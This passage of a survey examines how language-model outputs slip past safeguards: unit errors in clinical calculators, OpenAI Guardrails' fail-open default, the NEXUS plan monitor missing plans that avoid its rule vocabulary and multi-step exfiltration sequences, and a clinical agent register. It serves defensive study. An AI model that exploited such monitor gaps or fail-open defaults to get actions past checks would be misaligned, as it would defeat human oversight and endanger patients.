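Running code removed most arithmetic errors but very few unit errors, because Python multiplies numbers without checking their units. Looking up the formula reduced unit errors much more, presumably because the formula showed which units it required, a part of the interface specification that the model had been missing. With both kinds of help, the errors still occurred in about 9% of cases, excluding units that the model misread in the patient's notes, which the team counted separately.

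A low count of unit errors can also be misleading. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own work cut unit errors to 46, the lowest figure in the study. But answers missing a required value more than doubled, from 308 to 716, and the model cannot make a conversion error on a value it leaves out.

### A calculator library and model-written programs

If a deterministic program is exact, any remaining errors must come from its input. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, come close to measuring those errors separately. They used 1,100 medical calculations, 20 for each of 55 calculators. They wrote ordinary code for 22 of the calculators, covering 440 cases. Using two versions of Qwen2.5, they compared this library with having a model write a new program for each patient. An answer counted as correct if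 it was within 5% of the expected value, or exactly right for whole numbers and dates.

| Source of the values | Source of the formula | What calculates | Correct, 7B model | Correct, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | library | library | 100% | 100% |
| model reads the notes | library | library | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| given | given | program the model writes | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| given | given | the model itself | 83.6% | 91.5% |
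| model reads the notes | model's memory | program the model writes | 39.6% | 57.6% |

*(All figures are for the 440 cases that the library covers.)*

The library is exact when it receives the right values, but when a model reads those values from the notes, the same code fails to give a correct answer for 11 to 13 of the 440 patients. In the symbols of the insulin controller, *D* causes all of these failures and *S* causes none.

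An accuracy of 97% is good, but the prompt made the task easier by naming the calculator and listing every value it needed, which amounts to a clear interface specification. On the full set of cases, the library scored 34.9% with Mistral 7B reading the notes and 35.0% with Phi-3.5-mini. The library can answer only 40% of the cases, so its accuracy on those was about 87% with either model. The Qwen models' accuracy fell to about 81% when they saw only the first 250 words of each note.

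The library gave no answer in the other 660 cases because nobody had written code for those calculators. Model-written programs could attempt all 1,100, and the 32B model got 90.5% right when given the formula and values. In a sample of the remaining errors, Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found two kinds. Some programs were off by one band in a scoring table, and others added an unnecessary unit conversion. The unnecessary conversions are the reverse of the error that Wang and colleagues counted, where models failed to convert. A prompt that only reminds a model to convert units might therefore fix one error and encourage the other.

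An unnecessary conversion is hard to notice because the program runs normally and returns a number. Other faults made the programs crash or return nothing usable. Across all 1,100 cases, the 7B model's programs gave no answer 6.7% of the time and a wrong one 18.0% of the time. When the same model did the arithmetic itself, it always answered and was wrong 28.0% of the time. Writing a program therefore reduced errors and replaced some wrong answers with visible failures.

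Retrying didn't help much, even though failures that produce an error message are easy to retry. In the hardest condition, where the model supplied both the formula and the values, the team showed it the error message from any program that failed and let it try once more. Accuracy stayed at about 40% for the smaller model and 57% for the larger. An error message can help a model repair a program that crashes, but a program that uses the wrong weight can run without producing one.

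Stating the date format helped more. Dates in the notes were in the American order, month before day, but this information was missing from the original prompt. The team added two lines to the prompt, one on how to name variables and one on the order of the dates and how to handle them. Accuracy on the 60 date calculations then rose from 33% to 59% for the 7B model and from 93% to 100% for the 32B model. The team chose these lines after seeing results on the same test cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a missing date format is a very common gap in specifications.

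The researchers also audited the 55 formula texts they had been giving the models. They found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, and ten of those could not produce the expected answer. Some errors that they would have blamed on the models therefore came from the texts. They corrected the texts and ran the tests again.

### Range limits and unreadable replies

Taukoor and colleagues tested whether models could judge commands to industrial controllers that asked for values outside a machine's permitted range. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 such commands when it saw only the command, and 32 when the prompt also included the permitted ranges and other rules. Mistral Small 24B denied all 35 with either prompt, but without the ranges and rules it also denied all 49 harmless commands. With them, it denied 18 of the 49, so the larger model also needed the limits to tell harmless commands from out-of-range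 ones.

A range check in code would catch all 35 out-of-range commands if it received the right number in the right unit. The team also looked at the step that would supply the number, in which Mistral 7B turned each command into a proposed change to the controller. The model had the permitted ranges but no instruction to refuse anything. It proposed a change for 30 of the 35, and the parser could not read its replies to the other five.

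The other 97 hazardous commands, most of which asked to bypass a protection, produced no unreadable replies. If the five parsing failures had been distributed at random among the 132 hazardous commands, the chance of all five falling on out-of-range commands would be about one in a thousand. Taukoor and colleagues could not interpret those replies. The model may have broken the format by adding a remark about the impossible value. Five replies from one small model are not much evidence, but if the pattern is general, a safeguard's default for unreadable replies matters more than their overall number suggests, because a system that fails open would let through commands that are especially likely to be dangerous.

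The team counted the five unreadable replies as proposing no action, but not as refusals, which seems right. Excluding them would have changed the reported result from proposals for 123 of 132 hazardous commands to 123 of 127. When the team added an instruction to refuse unsafe commands, every reply to a hazardous command was readable, and out-of-range proposals fell from 30 to 7.

Taukoor and colleagues proved that no check that sees only a command's text can reliably judge commands whose safety depends on the machine's state. Adding the state to the prompt made correct answers possible but did not guarantee them. The models were tested on 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one state and unsafe in the other. Mistral Small 24B judged both cases correctly in 13 pairs, Qwen 2.5 14B in 11 and Mistral 7B in 4. Llama 3.1 8B did so in none, because it still denied nearly everything.

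### Evidence from newer models

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in these experiments. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions about spreadsheets and other data files. The researchers then altered the tables in ways that left the correct answer unchanged, such as reordering columns or converting values to another unit and changing the label to match. The share of previously solved tasks that a model failed after an alteration ranged from 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and was 13.2% for GPT-5.5. Adding rows clearly marked as not being observations caused the most failures for every model. These rates combine twelve kinds of alteration, so they don't show how often the change of unit alone caused a failure.

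Other alterations made a question impossible to answer, so a good model would decline or ask for clarification. All the models did this badly, and they did much worse when information conflicted than when it was missing. On a scale where 100% means declining every time for the right reason, the eight models together scored 16.5% when the team had deleted necessary information. They scored 0.46% when the table gave two values for the same fact or had the same heading on two different columns. For example, if a table had two columns headed "dose", one per day and one per kilogram, the models would nearly always pick one and calculate. In about three quarters of the failures that the team classified, the model answered without indicating any problem.

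Newer models still tend to guess when the data are ambiguous, even though GPT-5 could already read a clearly labeled value almost without error. None of these experiments measured how often the strongest models of late 2026 write a wrong unit or omit one. The 9% unit conversion error rate comes from an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024 and is probably far too high for current systems on the same calculations. Assuming a rate near zero would be just as risky, because all of these rates changed with the prompt, the schema and the extractor as well as the model. To estimate *p*, the chance that a proposed action is wrong, a developer would have to run cases with known answers through the complete system, including its extractor.

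## Safeguards in use: default settings, field tests and error logs

Many developers who put a check between a model and an action never decide what happens when the check cannot run, because the library they use sets a default.

### OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI publishes a library called Guardrails that adds safety checks to an application's calls to a language model. The developer lists the checks in a configuration file, and the library runs them before the call, during it or on the model's output. Some checks look for personal data such as phone numbers, while others filter links or flag violent content. A violation triggers a "tripwire", which sends the application an exception, an error signal it has to handle.

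A check may also fail to run, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library then reports that the tripwire was not triggered, and the request continues. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode". Developers can switch to "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an exception instead. The default was the same in the November 2025 and February 2026 versions of the guide.

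The name of OpenAI's fail-safe mode is unfortunate because the mode fails open, even though the older term "fail-safe defaults", from Saltzer and Schroeder, means failing closed. An engineer who learned the older meaning could assume from the heading that a broken check blocks the request, and leave the setting unchanged.

Failing open, or letting messages through when a check fails, can be a reasonable default. Suppose a recipe chatbot's moderation model goes down for ten minutes. Almost all the messages sent in that time are harmless, and the outage doesn't make any of them more likely to be harmful, so the chance of harm stays low. Failing closed would shut out every user.

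This argument is much weaker for OpenAI's own example. Unlike an outage, which ends by itself, a wrong model name stays wrong until somebody corrects it, and the check never runs in the meantime. The application gets the same "not triggered" result that a working check gives for a harmless message. In the strict mode, the first test request would raise an exception and the developer could fix the name in minutes. The strict mode is the better choice for software that proposes doses or payments, provided the application has a safe way to stop.

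In strict mode, the developer still has to decide what the application does with the exception, and a general error handler that logs it and continues would make the system fail open again. Strict mode also covers only checks that fail to run. The *Quickstart* does not explain what happens if a check runs but its model replies in a form that the library cannot read. Neither mode helps when a check runs normally on the wrong quantity, as the levothyroxine cap did with "1 mg".

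OpenAI's library has a separate default for agents that use tools. If a check finds a violation in a tool call, the library blocks that call but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. This resembles the quarantine that the UK's air traffic panel suggested for the faulty flight plan. The agent may then try again and make a different mistake, as the doctor in San Francisco did after the pharmacist sent back the first order.

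Documentation like this shows what a library is meant to do, but not how many developers keep the default or how often their checks fail to run.

### Format checks in 100 applications

In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined 100 open-source applications, as they stood in May 2024, that combined a language model with a searchable store of documents. The team screened more than 500 candidates to exclude toy projects, and most of the applications they chose used one of OpenAI's GPT models. They found 546 defects, and 77 of the applications had more than three types of defect. The first difficulty they name for developers is that language models lack interface specifications.

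Of the 100 applications, 83 did not check the format of the text they passed to the model. In 26, the model's output was sometimes unsuitable for the program or display that received it. The first figure counts applications that lacked a precaution and the second counts those with a fault, so comparing them does not establish whether inputs or outputs cause more trouble. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary request goes wrong.

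Both kinds of defect can either raise an error or go unreported. Auto-GPT, an early agent program, read every text file with the same character encoding and stopped with an error when a file used a different one. PDF-ChatBot, which answers questions about documents, treated a scanned PDF as an empty file and answered anyway. On the output side, the finance module of the application h2oGPT required JSON and failed visibly when the model used another notation. Sometimes the JSON was readable but the dollar sign was missing or the time was in the wrong format, and the software kept running but worked incorrectly.

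Shao and colleagues also tested DB-GPT, which turns questions into database queries. Of the queries it produced for 1,534 questions, 24% had syntax errors. The database reported each error, but DB-GPT showed the user only a generic failure message. Simple rules or a second attempt with the error message could have repaired 26.9% of the faulty queries. The count of syntax errors leaves out queries that have correct syntax but select the wrong column, which return data without an error message.

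The team started with more than 3,000 reports from users and developers, confirmed 320, and sorted the defects into 18 patterns. They then checked all 100 applications for each pattern. This makes the study more useful than a collection of bug reports, because the team could find defects even in applications whose users had never complained. They would still have struggled to find a type of failure that nobody had reported in any application.

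The figures are old for this field. Constrained decoding now prevents many of the output errors, although it would add a missing dollar sign only if the schema required one. The broader problem has persisted, and *LIDL* (2026), a tool for locating faults in software that uses language models, still lists unvalidated prompt formats and mismatched output schemas as common defects. A better model also does not help when the application cannot open a text file.

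### A vancomycin assistant with a perfect calculator

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Pharmacists therefore measure the drug in the patient's blood and calculate how to adjust the dose. A system called TDM-AID drafts dosing advice. Ordinary code does the calculations, GPT-4o interprets the results, and a search component supplies guidelines.

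Researchers tested it on 30 past cases from Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah in Malaysia. Two pharmacists scored the drafts against the advice that the hospital's pharmacists had originally given. Apolitical, a network for public servants, summarizes the results:

| Part of the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Calculations done by code | 100% |
| Clinical judgment and main recommendations | 83% (median) |
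| Predictions | 58% |
| When to take the next blood sample | 0% |

The system recommended a dose above a safety screening threshold in five of the 30 cases (17%). The threshold for daily doses was 4 g.

Since the calculations were right, the excessive doses almost certainly came from the steps that relied on GPT-4o. In TDM-AID, the model ran after the code and could recommend too much even when the calculation was correct. The calculator library that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested used the model before the code, and the model sometimes gave the code the wrong values. A developer's report that the calculator is exact covers only that component, not the final output that the patient would receive.

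The researchers used the threshold to score the drafts afterwards. A hard limit at the same level, placed between GPT-4o and the pharmacist, would probably have stopped all five, but only if its extractor read the whole instruction. For example, a draft might recommend 1.5 g every eight hours, which is 4.5 g a day. A rule that compared only the first number, 1.5, with the daily limit of 4 would allow it.

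Doses exceeded the screening threshold in five of the 30 cases, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. A dose above the threshold may also be right for an unusual patient. The team used old cases, so no patient was at risk. Because the pharmacists reviewed every draft, including those below the threshold, they found that the advice on blood samples failed in all 30. A log of threshold violations would have contained only the five high doses and would not have shown this problem.

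### Risks in fields that the rules do not read

A safeguard can also receive the right information but have no rule that uses it. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that examines an agent's plan before any step runs. For each step, the plan lists the tool, its arguments (the values passed to it), the permissions required, and labels such as "irreversible". The monitor applies nine fixed rules, scans the arguments for things like passwords, and calculates a risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or sends it back for revision. If no rule applies and the score is low, it allows the plan.

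In one example, a smart lock user wanted a guest to have access between 2 and 3 p.m. The agent chose the right tool but set the argument "permanent" to true, which was valid under the schema but contradicted the request. The rules that checked single steps classified the call as an ordinary grant of access and allowed it.

The team added a rule that asks the user to confirm any grant marked permanent, recurring or indefinite. On the smart-home cases in R-Judge, a public collection of agent records, this raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.462 to 0.518. (F1 penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Because the rule relies on the terms used by the lock's software, it would miss a permanent grant if another manufacturer represented it with a blank end date.

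In another record, the agent looked up "Jason" and emailed the wrong Jason Smith. The address was well formed and came from a real search result, much as DVL was a real waypoint in the wrong country. Hossain and colleagues suggest a rule to detect when a name matches several records, but leave it for future work.

Hossain and colleagues also wrote a stress test of 200 plans that avoided the vocabulary of the monitor's rules. For 165 of these, the right response was to block, confirm or revise. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of the 165 the monitor allowed. The reported recall (the share of such plans that it caught) of 93.9% implies 10, the table of verdicts adds up to 23, and the stated rate of 21.2% implies 35. The highest figure is probably correct, because only it fits the reported overall accuracy of 74.5%. The monitor also stopped or questioned 16 of the 35 safe plans.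 Hossain and colleagues attribute some of the wrongly allowed plans to risks in the content of arguments that no rule covered.

The obvious response is to read the arguments, and the smart lock is better evidence for doing so than the F1 scores that Hossain and colleagues report from an easier test of 128 plans. For plans involving sensitive data, the F1 score was 0.273 with the rules alone and 1.000 with the full monitor, which also scans arguments. But they also report that the two versions made the same safe-or-unsafe decisions throughout that test, which cannot be true if the scores are correct.

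Some risks don't appear in any single step. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it, and then send an ordinary network request that contains the summary. In a test with 95 such unsafe sequences, the monitor caught none when it judged each turn separately and all 95 when it kept a record of earlier turns. Judging turns separately repeats the light-curtain problem, with the earlier turns as the missing state. The same team wrote both the sequences and the rules, which limits what the perfect score shows. The team has not yet tested the monitor on agents doing real work, so none of these results gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

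### One clinical system's register of failures

In 2026 the developers of a clinical pharmacy system published a register of 31 failures and suspected failures found in testing. Several language-model agents work on each case in turn. One drafts a care plan from the patient's records, another audits the draft against regulations, and a third looks for reasons to disagree with it. A traffic-light signal then shows the pharmacist how urgently the case needs review. All the patients were invented, and the tests covered only four cases over 81 runs, so the register gives no failure rates for real hospitals. It describes the cause of each failure and the repair, which developers seldom publish.

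Many of the entries concern programs that misread an agent's verdict. One parser searched for the word "dissent" anywhere in the third agent's report, so it recorded a disagreement when a report that agreed with the draft used the word in its explanation. That error was on the side of caution. The same parser gave unrecognized types of objection a yellow light, which the developers changed to red. But their table of overall verdicts still defaults to green, so an unrecognized verdict gets the least urgent signal unless another rule raises it.

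A second parser extracted only one type of violation from the audit, so the next program received an incomplete list and sent the pharmacist an unrevised draft that broke the rules.

In another failure, a parser added its own technical warnings to the list of clinical violations. The next program treated them as faults in the care plan and sent the plan back to the drafting agent for revision. The agent had nothing to correct and refused, and its refusal overwrote an approved plan of 91,479 characters. Similarly, Ariane 5's main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data.

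Safeguards caused interface errors too. The system calculates how old each laboratory result is, so that the agents don't rely on stale data. Notes from this check ended up in the date fields of the patient's record, which permit only a date. The developers later gave these notes their own field.

The developers also deleted a rule by accident while rewriting specific rules as general ones. It checked for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The deletion didn't cause a crash because the software could run without the rule.

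They restored the rule and added a broader one. If a patient takes two or more medicines, the advice must contain a phrase such as "drug interaction" or "contraindicated with". This catches advice that doesn't mention interactions. It would presumably also accept the sentence "no significant drug interaction" when there was one, because the rule checks for words, not for whether the assessment is right.

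The developers had also written a function to calculate a patient's age from the date of birth, but they never connected it to the agents. The agents worked out the age themselves instead and got 85 in one run and 86 in another. This discrepancy revealed the fault, but the logs would have looked consistent if the model had made the same mistake every time.

A record of how often a safeguard fires may not reveal this kind of fault. After the long care plan was lost, the developers added a check that rejects any revision less than half as long as the previous draft. It never fired in 81 recorded runs, which would be expected whether it was working and had nothing to catch or had never been connected. The developers traced the code to satisfy themselves that the check would work, but feeding it a deliberately short revision would test it more directly.

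Totals from a log can mislead even when every entry is accurate. The auditing agent found 43 violations in 8 runs at one stage of development and 113 in 23 runs at a later stage, so the average fell slightly, from 5.4 violations per run to 4.9. The developers thought the total had risen because better source material exposed hidden problems.

The developers found nearly all the failures they list as closed by watching runs or adding instruments to the software, so something had to look wrong first. They found one by studying the design, in which the traffic light depended entirely on the output of the agent that looked for reasons to disagree. A patient with a toxic level of the heart drug digoxin could therefore get a yellow light if that agent raised no concern. The developers added a rule that reads the drug level and symptoms directly from the patient's record and turns the light red.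 In later runs of that case, the light was red every time, although the agent agreed with the draft in 37.5% of them.

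## Remedies tested in medicine and engineering

Hospitals and software engineers have tried several remedies for wrong units and misread numbers, and researchers have measured how well some of them work. A few remedies make the error impossible, others detect it afterwards, and the rest rely on a person to notice it. Safety specialists usually prefer them in that order, but the measurements only partly support this ranking.

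### Limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. On a basic pump, the nurse enters the rate in milliliters per hour. A "smart" pump also stores a drug library, a list of the hospital's drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits. The nurse selects the drug, enters the patient's weight if the dose depends on it, and sets the rate. The pump warns the nurse if the resulting dose is above a soft limit and will not start if it is above a hard one.

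In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) tested a set of limits before a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki began using them. They started with two years of the unit's own error reports. Of the 601 reports, 21 concerned a wrong infusion rate, and 11 of those described how the mistake happened. Six of the 11 involved a misplaced decimal point, such as a norepinephrine infusion running at 0.3 milliliters an hour instead of 0.03. In another, someone confused a dose in milligrams with a rate in milliliters per hour.

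The team set a soft upper limit for each of four drugs at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, in 226 tests. None of the 32 usual doses raised an alert. The team also multiplied each usual dose by 2, 5 and 10:

| Drug | Limit divided by lowest usual dose | Alerts for 2-fold errors | Alerts for 5-fold errors | Alerts for 10-fold errors |
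|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin flush | 1.8 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Fentanyl | 4.4 | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Norepinephrine | 5.5 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Dopamine | 8.3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| All four | | 12 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

As with levothyroxine, an error is certain to raise an alert only if it multiplies the dose by more than the ratio in the second column. The lowest usual dose of dopamine was 2 micrograms per kilogram a minute. A fivefold error would make it 10, which is an ordinary dose for another baby, so a limit that allows that dose cannot catch the error.

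In the other 98 tests, the team programmed one drug at a rate meant for another, and only 24 triggered an alert. For example, fentanyl programmed at norepinephrine's rate of 0.3 milliliters an hour would give the 1 kg baby 1.5 micrograms per kilogram an hour. A baby that small is almost certainly premature, and the highest usual dose for premature babies was 1 microgram per kilogram an hour. But the library had a single fentanyl limit of 2.2, based on the dose for full-term babies, so the pump accepted the rate. A separate limit for premature babies would have caught this error.

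Kuitunen and colleagues suggest sending the rate from the electronic order straight to the pump, so that nobody has to retype it. This would prevent many mix-ups, but it adds another interface. They note that some hospitals with such connections have found that the dosing units in the drug library differed from those in the patient's record and those staff usually used when programming pumps.

The tests covered only when a pump raises an alert, and an alert alone does not prevent an error. The limits were all soft, so a nurse could have overridden every alert. They were also all upper limits, so they would have missed one of the six decimal errors in the reports, which produced a tenth of the intended rate.

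### Infusions outside the drug library

In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) analyzed about 370,000 infusion starts from everyday use of such pumps in a Cincinnati neonatal intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some by as much as 29 times. The team reviewed 20 of these attempts by hand and found 15 real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster, because filling it at the prescribed rate took an hour and their patients needed the drug urgently.

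Doses above a soft maximum triggered 10,168 alerts. Nurses overrode 79% of them and canceled or reprogrammed the infusion in the other 2,093 cases. Many of the overrides were probably correct. In one month a single patient accounted for 75% of all alerts, and repeated alerts most often involved dying babies whose doctors had deliberately raised their doses of painkillers and sedatives far above the normal range. The pumps had no setting for these exceptions.

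The soft minimum dose limits produced about a third of all alerts, and nurses overrode 65% of those. Melton and colleagues think these alerts have little potential to reduce harm. A much looser minimum, such as a hundredth of the usual dose, would rarely interrupt anyone and would still catch doses entered in micrograms instead of milligrams.

None of these limits applied to the 13% of infusions, about 48,000, that nurses started in the pump's basic mode, where the pump receives a rate and a volume but no drug name or concentration. Without the drug name and concentration, the pump can't check whether the rate is safe, because one milliliter an hour may be safe for one drug and lethal for another. Nurses told the team that the library lacked many of the fluids they used. Nurses can also use basic mode to get around a hard limit by canceling the blocked infusion and restarting it outside the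 library.

Other hospitals use their libraries less. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, found that staff at a Bogotá hospital ran only 66% of 35,738 infusions through the library in its first year. The pumps there recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks, a rate more than 300 times as high as in Cincinnati. The hospital probably set its limits close to the doses that very sick adults need, since carelessness among nurses surely can't explain so large a difference. The hard limit for norepinephrine was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram a minute, and the blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The block count gives equal weight to 0.9, which someone may well have chosen carefully, and 280, which was almost certainly a mistake.

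For the same reason, a count of blocks is a poor measure of harm prevented. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues write that the pumps prevented 76% of potential adverse events. That figure appears to be the share of blocks that involved three drugs, which doesn't measure how many patients would have been harmed.

*Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* (Park, You and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine projects and experiments on infusion-rate errors. Only two reduced the errors. One continuously collected incident reports and acted on them, and the other reduced interruptions.

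### Milliliters, spoons and syringes

Parents who give liquid medicine at home have no software to check the dose, so the label and the measuring tool have to prevent dosing errors. "Teaspoon" is confusing because it means both a 5-milliliter unit and a piece of cutlery. In *Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka*, more than 93% of household spoons delivered less than the expected volume.

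The measuring device packaged with a liquid medicine may not match the label. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes an analysis of 200 top-selling liquid medicines for children, 99% of which had some inconsistency between the dosing directions and the markings on the device. The unit can also change between the prescription and the pharmacy label. NEJM Journal Watch reports on 649 children's prescriptions. Doctors wrote 68% of them in milliliters, but only 62% of the pharmacy labels used milliliters alone.

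The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended metric dosing in 2015. Some of the evidence came from *Unit of measurement used and parent medication dosing errors* (Yin, Dreyer and colleagues, 2014). The researchers watched 287 parents measure a dose and counted an error when a parent missed the intended dose by more than 20%. Of the parents who used teaspoons or tablespoons, 42.5% made an error, compared with 27.6% of those who used only milliliters. After the researchers adjusted for education and other differences, the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of none) were 2.3 times as high for parents who used spoon units.

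Those parents had not been assigned a unit at random, so the ones who used milliliters may have been more careful. Yin's group then ran two randomized experiments. In *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools* (2016), 2,110 parents each measured nine doses. Pairing a teaspoon label with a tool marked in both milliliters and teaspoons raised the odds of an error by a factor of only 1.2, compared with using milliliters alone on both. Using a cup instead of a syringe raised the odds by a factor of 4.6. In *Pictograms, Units and Dosing Tools, and Parent Medication Errors* (2017), with 491 parents, labels and tools that used both units raised the odds by a factor of 1.3 compared with milliliters alone.

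The effect was probably smaller in the experiments because every parent received a proper measuring tool. In the 2014 study, 16.7% of parents used a nonstandard instrument, which explained part of the link between spoon units and errors. Much of the benefit of a metric label may therefore come from discouraging parents from using kitchen spoons.

The 2017 experiment also counted large errors, meaning more than twice the correct dose, and using both units raised the odds of these by a factor of 2.5. This makes sense because a parent who reads 1 milliliter as 1 teaspoon gives five times the dose, while most smaller errors come from imprecise measuring. Metric-only labels seem to reduce errors from confusing units, but they don't affect other errors. In both experiments, more than 80% of parents got at least one of their nine doses wrong.

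Marking the correct dose on the measuring tool can work much better than giving spoken instructions. A study in the review *Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting* compared three ways of explaining a dose. With a prescription and spoken instructions, 37% of carers measured the dose correctly. With a syringe and a demonstration, 83% did, and with a line marked on the syringe at the right dose, all of them did. The line means the carer doesn't have to read a number or a unit. However, a carer will also follow a line in the wrong place, and somebody has to move the line when the child's dose changes.

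### Weight in kilograms only

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices has long advised hospitals to weigh patients and record their weight only in metric units. Many pumps use the weight to calculate the dose limit, so a wrong weight can make the limit ineffective as well as change the dose. In the Helsinki tests, the soft limit for the 1 kg baby's fentanyl was 0.44 milliliters an hour. If a nurse entered the baby's weight as 2.2, the figure in pounds, the limit would rise to about 0.97. A twofold error that set the rate to 0.8 instead of 0.4 would then pass without an alert.

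A scale that can display only kilograms prevents this error at the source, much as Abbott's factory lock did for glucose meters. But if a child isn't weighed in an emergency, a parent who is asked for the weight may answer in pounds.

### Banned abbreviations and required fields

A handwritten "10U" of insulin can look like 100, and "1.0 mg" becomes 10 mg if the reader misses the decimal point. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has therefore kept a "Do Not Use" list since 2004. It bans "U" for units, trailing zeros after a decimal point, and decimals without a leading zero.

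Hospitals that adopt lists of banned abbreviations see fewer of them. In *The effectiveness of a 'Do Not Use' list*, Samaranayake, Cheung and colleagues (2014) found that use of the banned abbreviations at a Hong Kong hospital fell from 7.8% to 3.3% after the list was introduced, and to 1.3% after a reminder. But prescribers still used other unapproved abbreviations, which the list did not ban, in the instructions for 19.2% of drugs.

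Alshaikh, Mayet and colleagues (2013), in *Intervention to reduce the use of unsafe abbreviations in a teaching hospital*, tried education first. In 7,000 orders at a Riyadh hospital, the number of unsafe abbreviations fell from 1,980 to 1,489. After the hospital banned them and ran a second campaign, the number fell to 710. The study had no comparison group, and its totals combine many kinds of abbreviation, so they do not show the effect of the rule about trailing zeros. AHRQ PSNet also warns that audits by pharmacy staff may miss some banned abbreviations.

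In *A randomized-controlled trial of computerized alerts to reduce unapproved medication abbreviation use*, Myers, Gojraty and colleagues (2011) tested two ways for software to handle banned abbreviations. Their small trial randomly assigned 59 junior doctors to three groups. The note-writing software made one group correct the abbreviations themselves, alerted another group and corrected the abbreviations automatically, and gave the third group no alerts. The team then checked the doctors' handwritten notes, which the software could not check. Forced correction reduced the abbreviations most in these notes, while automatic correction did no better than no alert.

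Automatic correction fixes abbreviations in electronic notes, but the doctors who had it still used them when they wrote by hand. It can also choose the wrong meaning when an abbreviation has two, such as "d" for day or dose.

Electronic prescribing systems require prescribers to enter each part of an order. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* measured the change in errors at two Australian hospitals. Procedural errors, such as unclear or incomplete orders, fell by 90.2% on one ward and 93.6% across the wards at the other hospital. Clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, did not fall significantly on any ward, and on one they rose from 0.99 to 1.70 per admission. Similarly, a language model's output can match a required schema and still contain wrong values.

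### How unit-aware types work

A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects operations that make no sense, such as multiplying a name by a date. Most languages treat 5 newtons and 5 pounds as the same kind of number. Andrew Kennedy's Cambridge thesis, *Programming Languages and Dimensions* (1996), worked out how to make the unit part of the type, and Microsoft later built the idea into its language F#. In F#, a programmer could declare the units from the Mars Climate Orbiter like this:

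```
[<Measure>] type N      // newton
[<Measure>] type lbf    // pound-force
[<Measure>] type s      // second

let a = 100.0<N s>
let b = 20.0<lbf s>
let total = a + b       // rejected before the program runs
```

Addition requires both numbers to have the same unit. The checker compares newton-seconds with pound-force seconds, finds that they differ, and refuses to build the program. To fix it, the programmer has to supply a conversion factor with its own unit:

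```
let k = 4.448<N/lbf>
let total = a + b * k   // accepted: about 189 N s
```

When the program multiplies b, in pound-force seconds, by the conversion factor k, in newtons per pound-force, the checker multiplies the units too. The pound-force cancels, leaving newton-seconds. If the programmer divided by k instead, the units would not cancel and the checker would reject the line. The checker cannot detect a wrong number in the factor, such as 4.848 instead of 4.448.

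Kennedy treated units as algebraic objects that a program can multiply and invert. The checker can therefore work out most units by solving equations, so the programmer does not have to label every variable. Kennedy also proved that a program that passes the check does not depend on the choice of units. If someone rescales all the inputs consistently, the outputs rescale to match.

Unit-aware types might not have saved the orbiter. SM_FORCES and the navigation software exchanged a file of plain numbers, and each program could have passed the check by itself. The navigation programmers would have labeled the incoming numbers as newton-seconds, as the specification required, and the checker would have accepted the label. F# also discards units when it compiles a program, so the running program could not have used them to check the file. Unit-aware types protect calculations inside a program,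 but when the program receives outside input, whether a file or a language model's reply, it still has to read a unit label and compare it with the one it expects.

### Unit errors in robot software

Few programmers use unit-aware types, so researchers have looked for unit errors in ordinary code. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a checker for robot software. Many robots use shared message formats in which each field has a standard unit, such as meters per second for forward speed. The checker follows these units through a program's arithmetic and reports any line that adds or compares quantities with different units, such as a speed and a turning rate.

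The team ran the checker on 213 open-source systems and found inconsistencies in 11% of them. Of its high-confidence warnings, 87% were correct. That is far better than most prescribing alerts, and it required no extra work from the programmers. However, the checker relies on programmers using the message formats properly. If a programmer put a height in feet into a field meant for meters, every later line would look consistent.

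Checking units does not catch every mismatch. Two positions can both be in meters but measured from different starting points, such as a robot's base and its camera. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) describes a type checker for these frames of reference.

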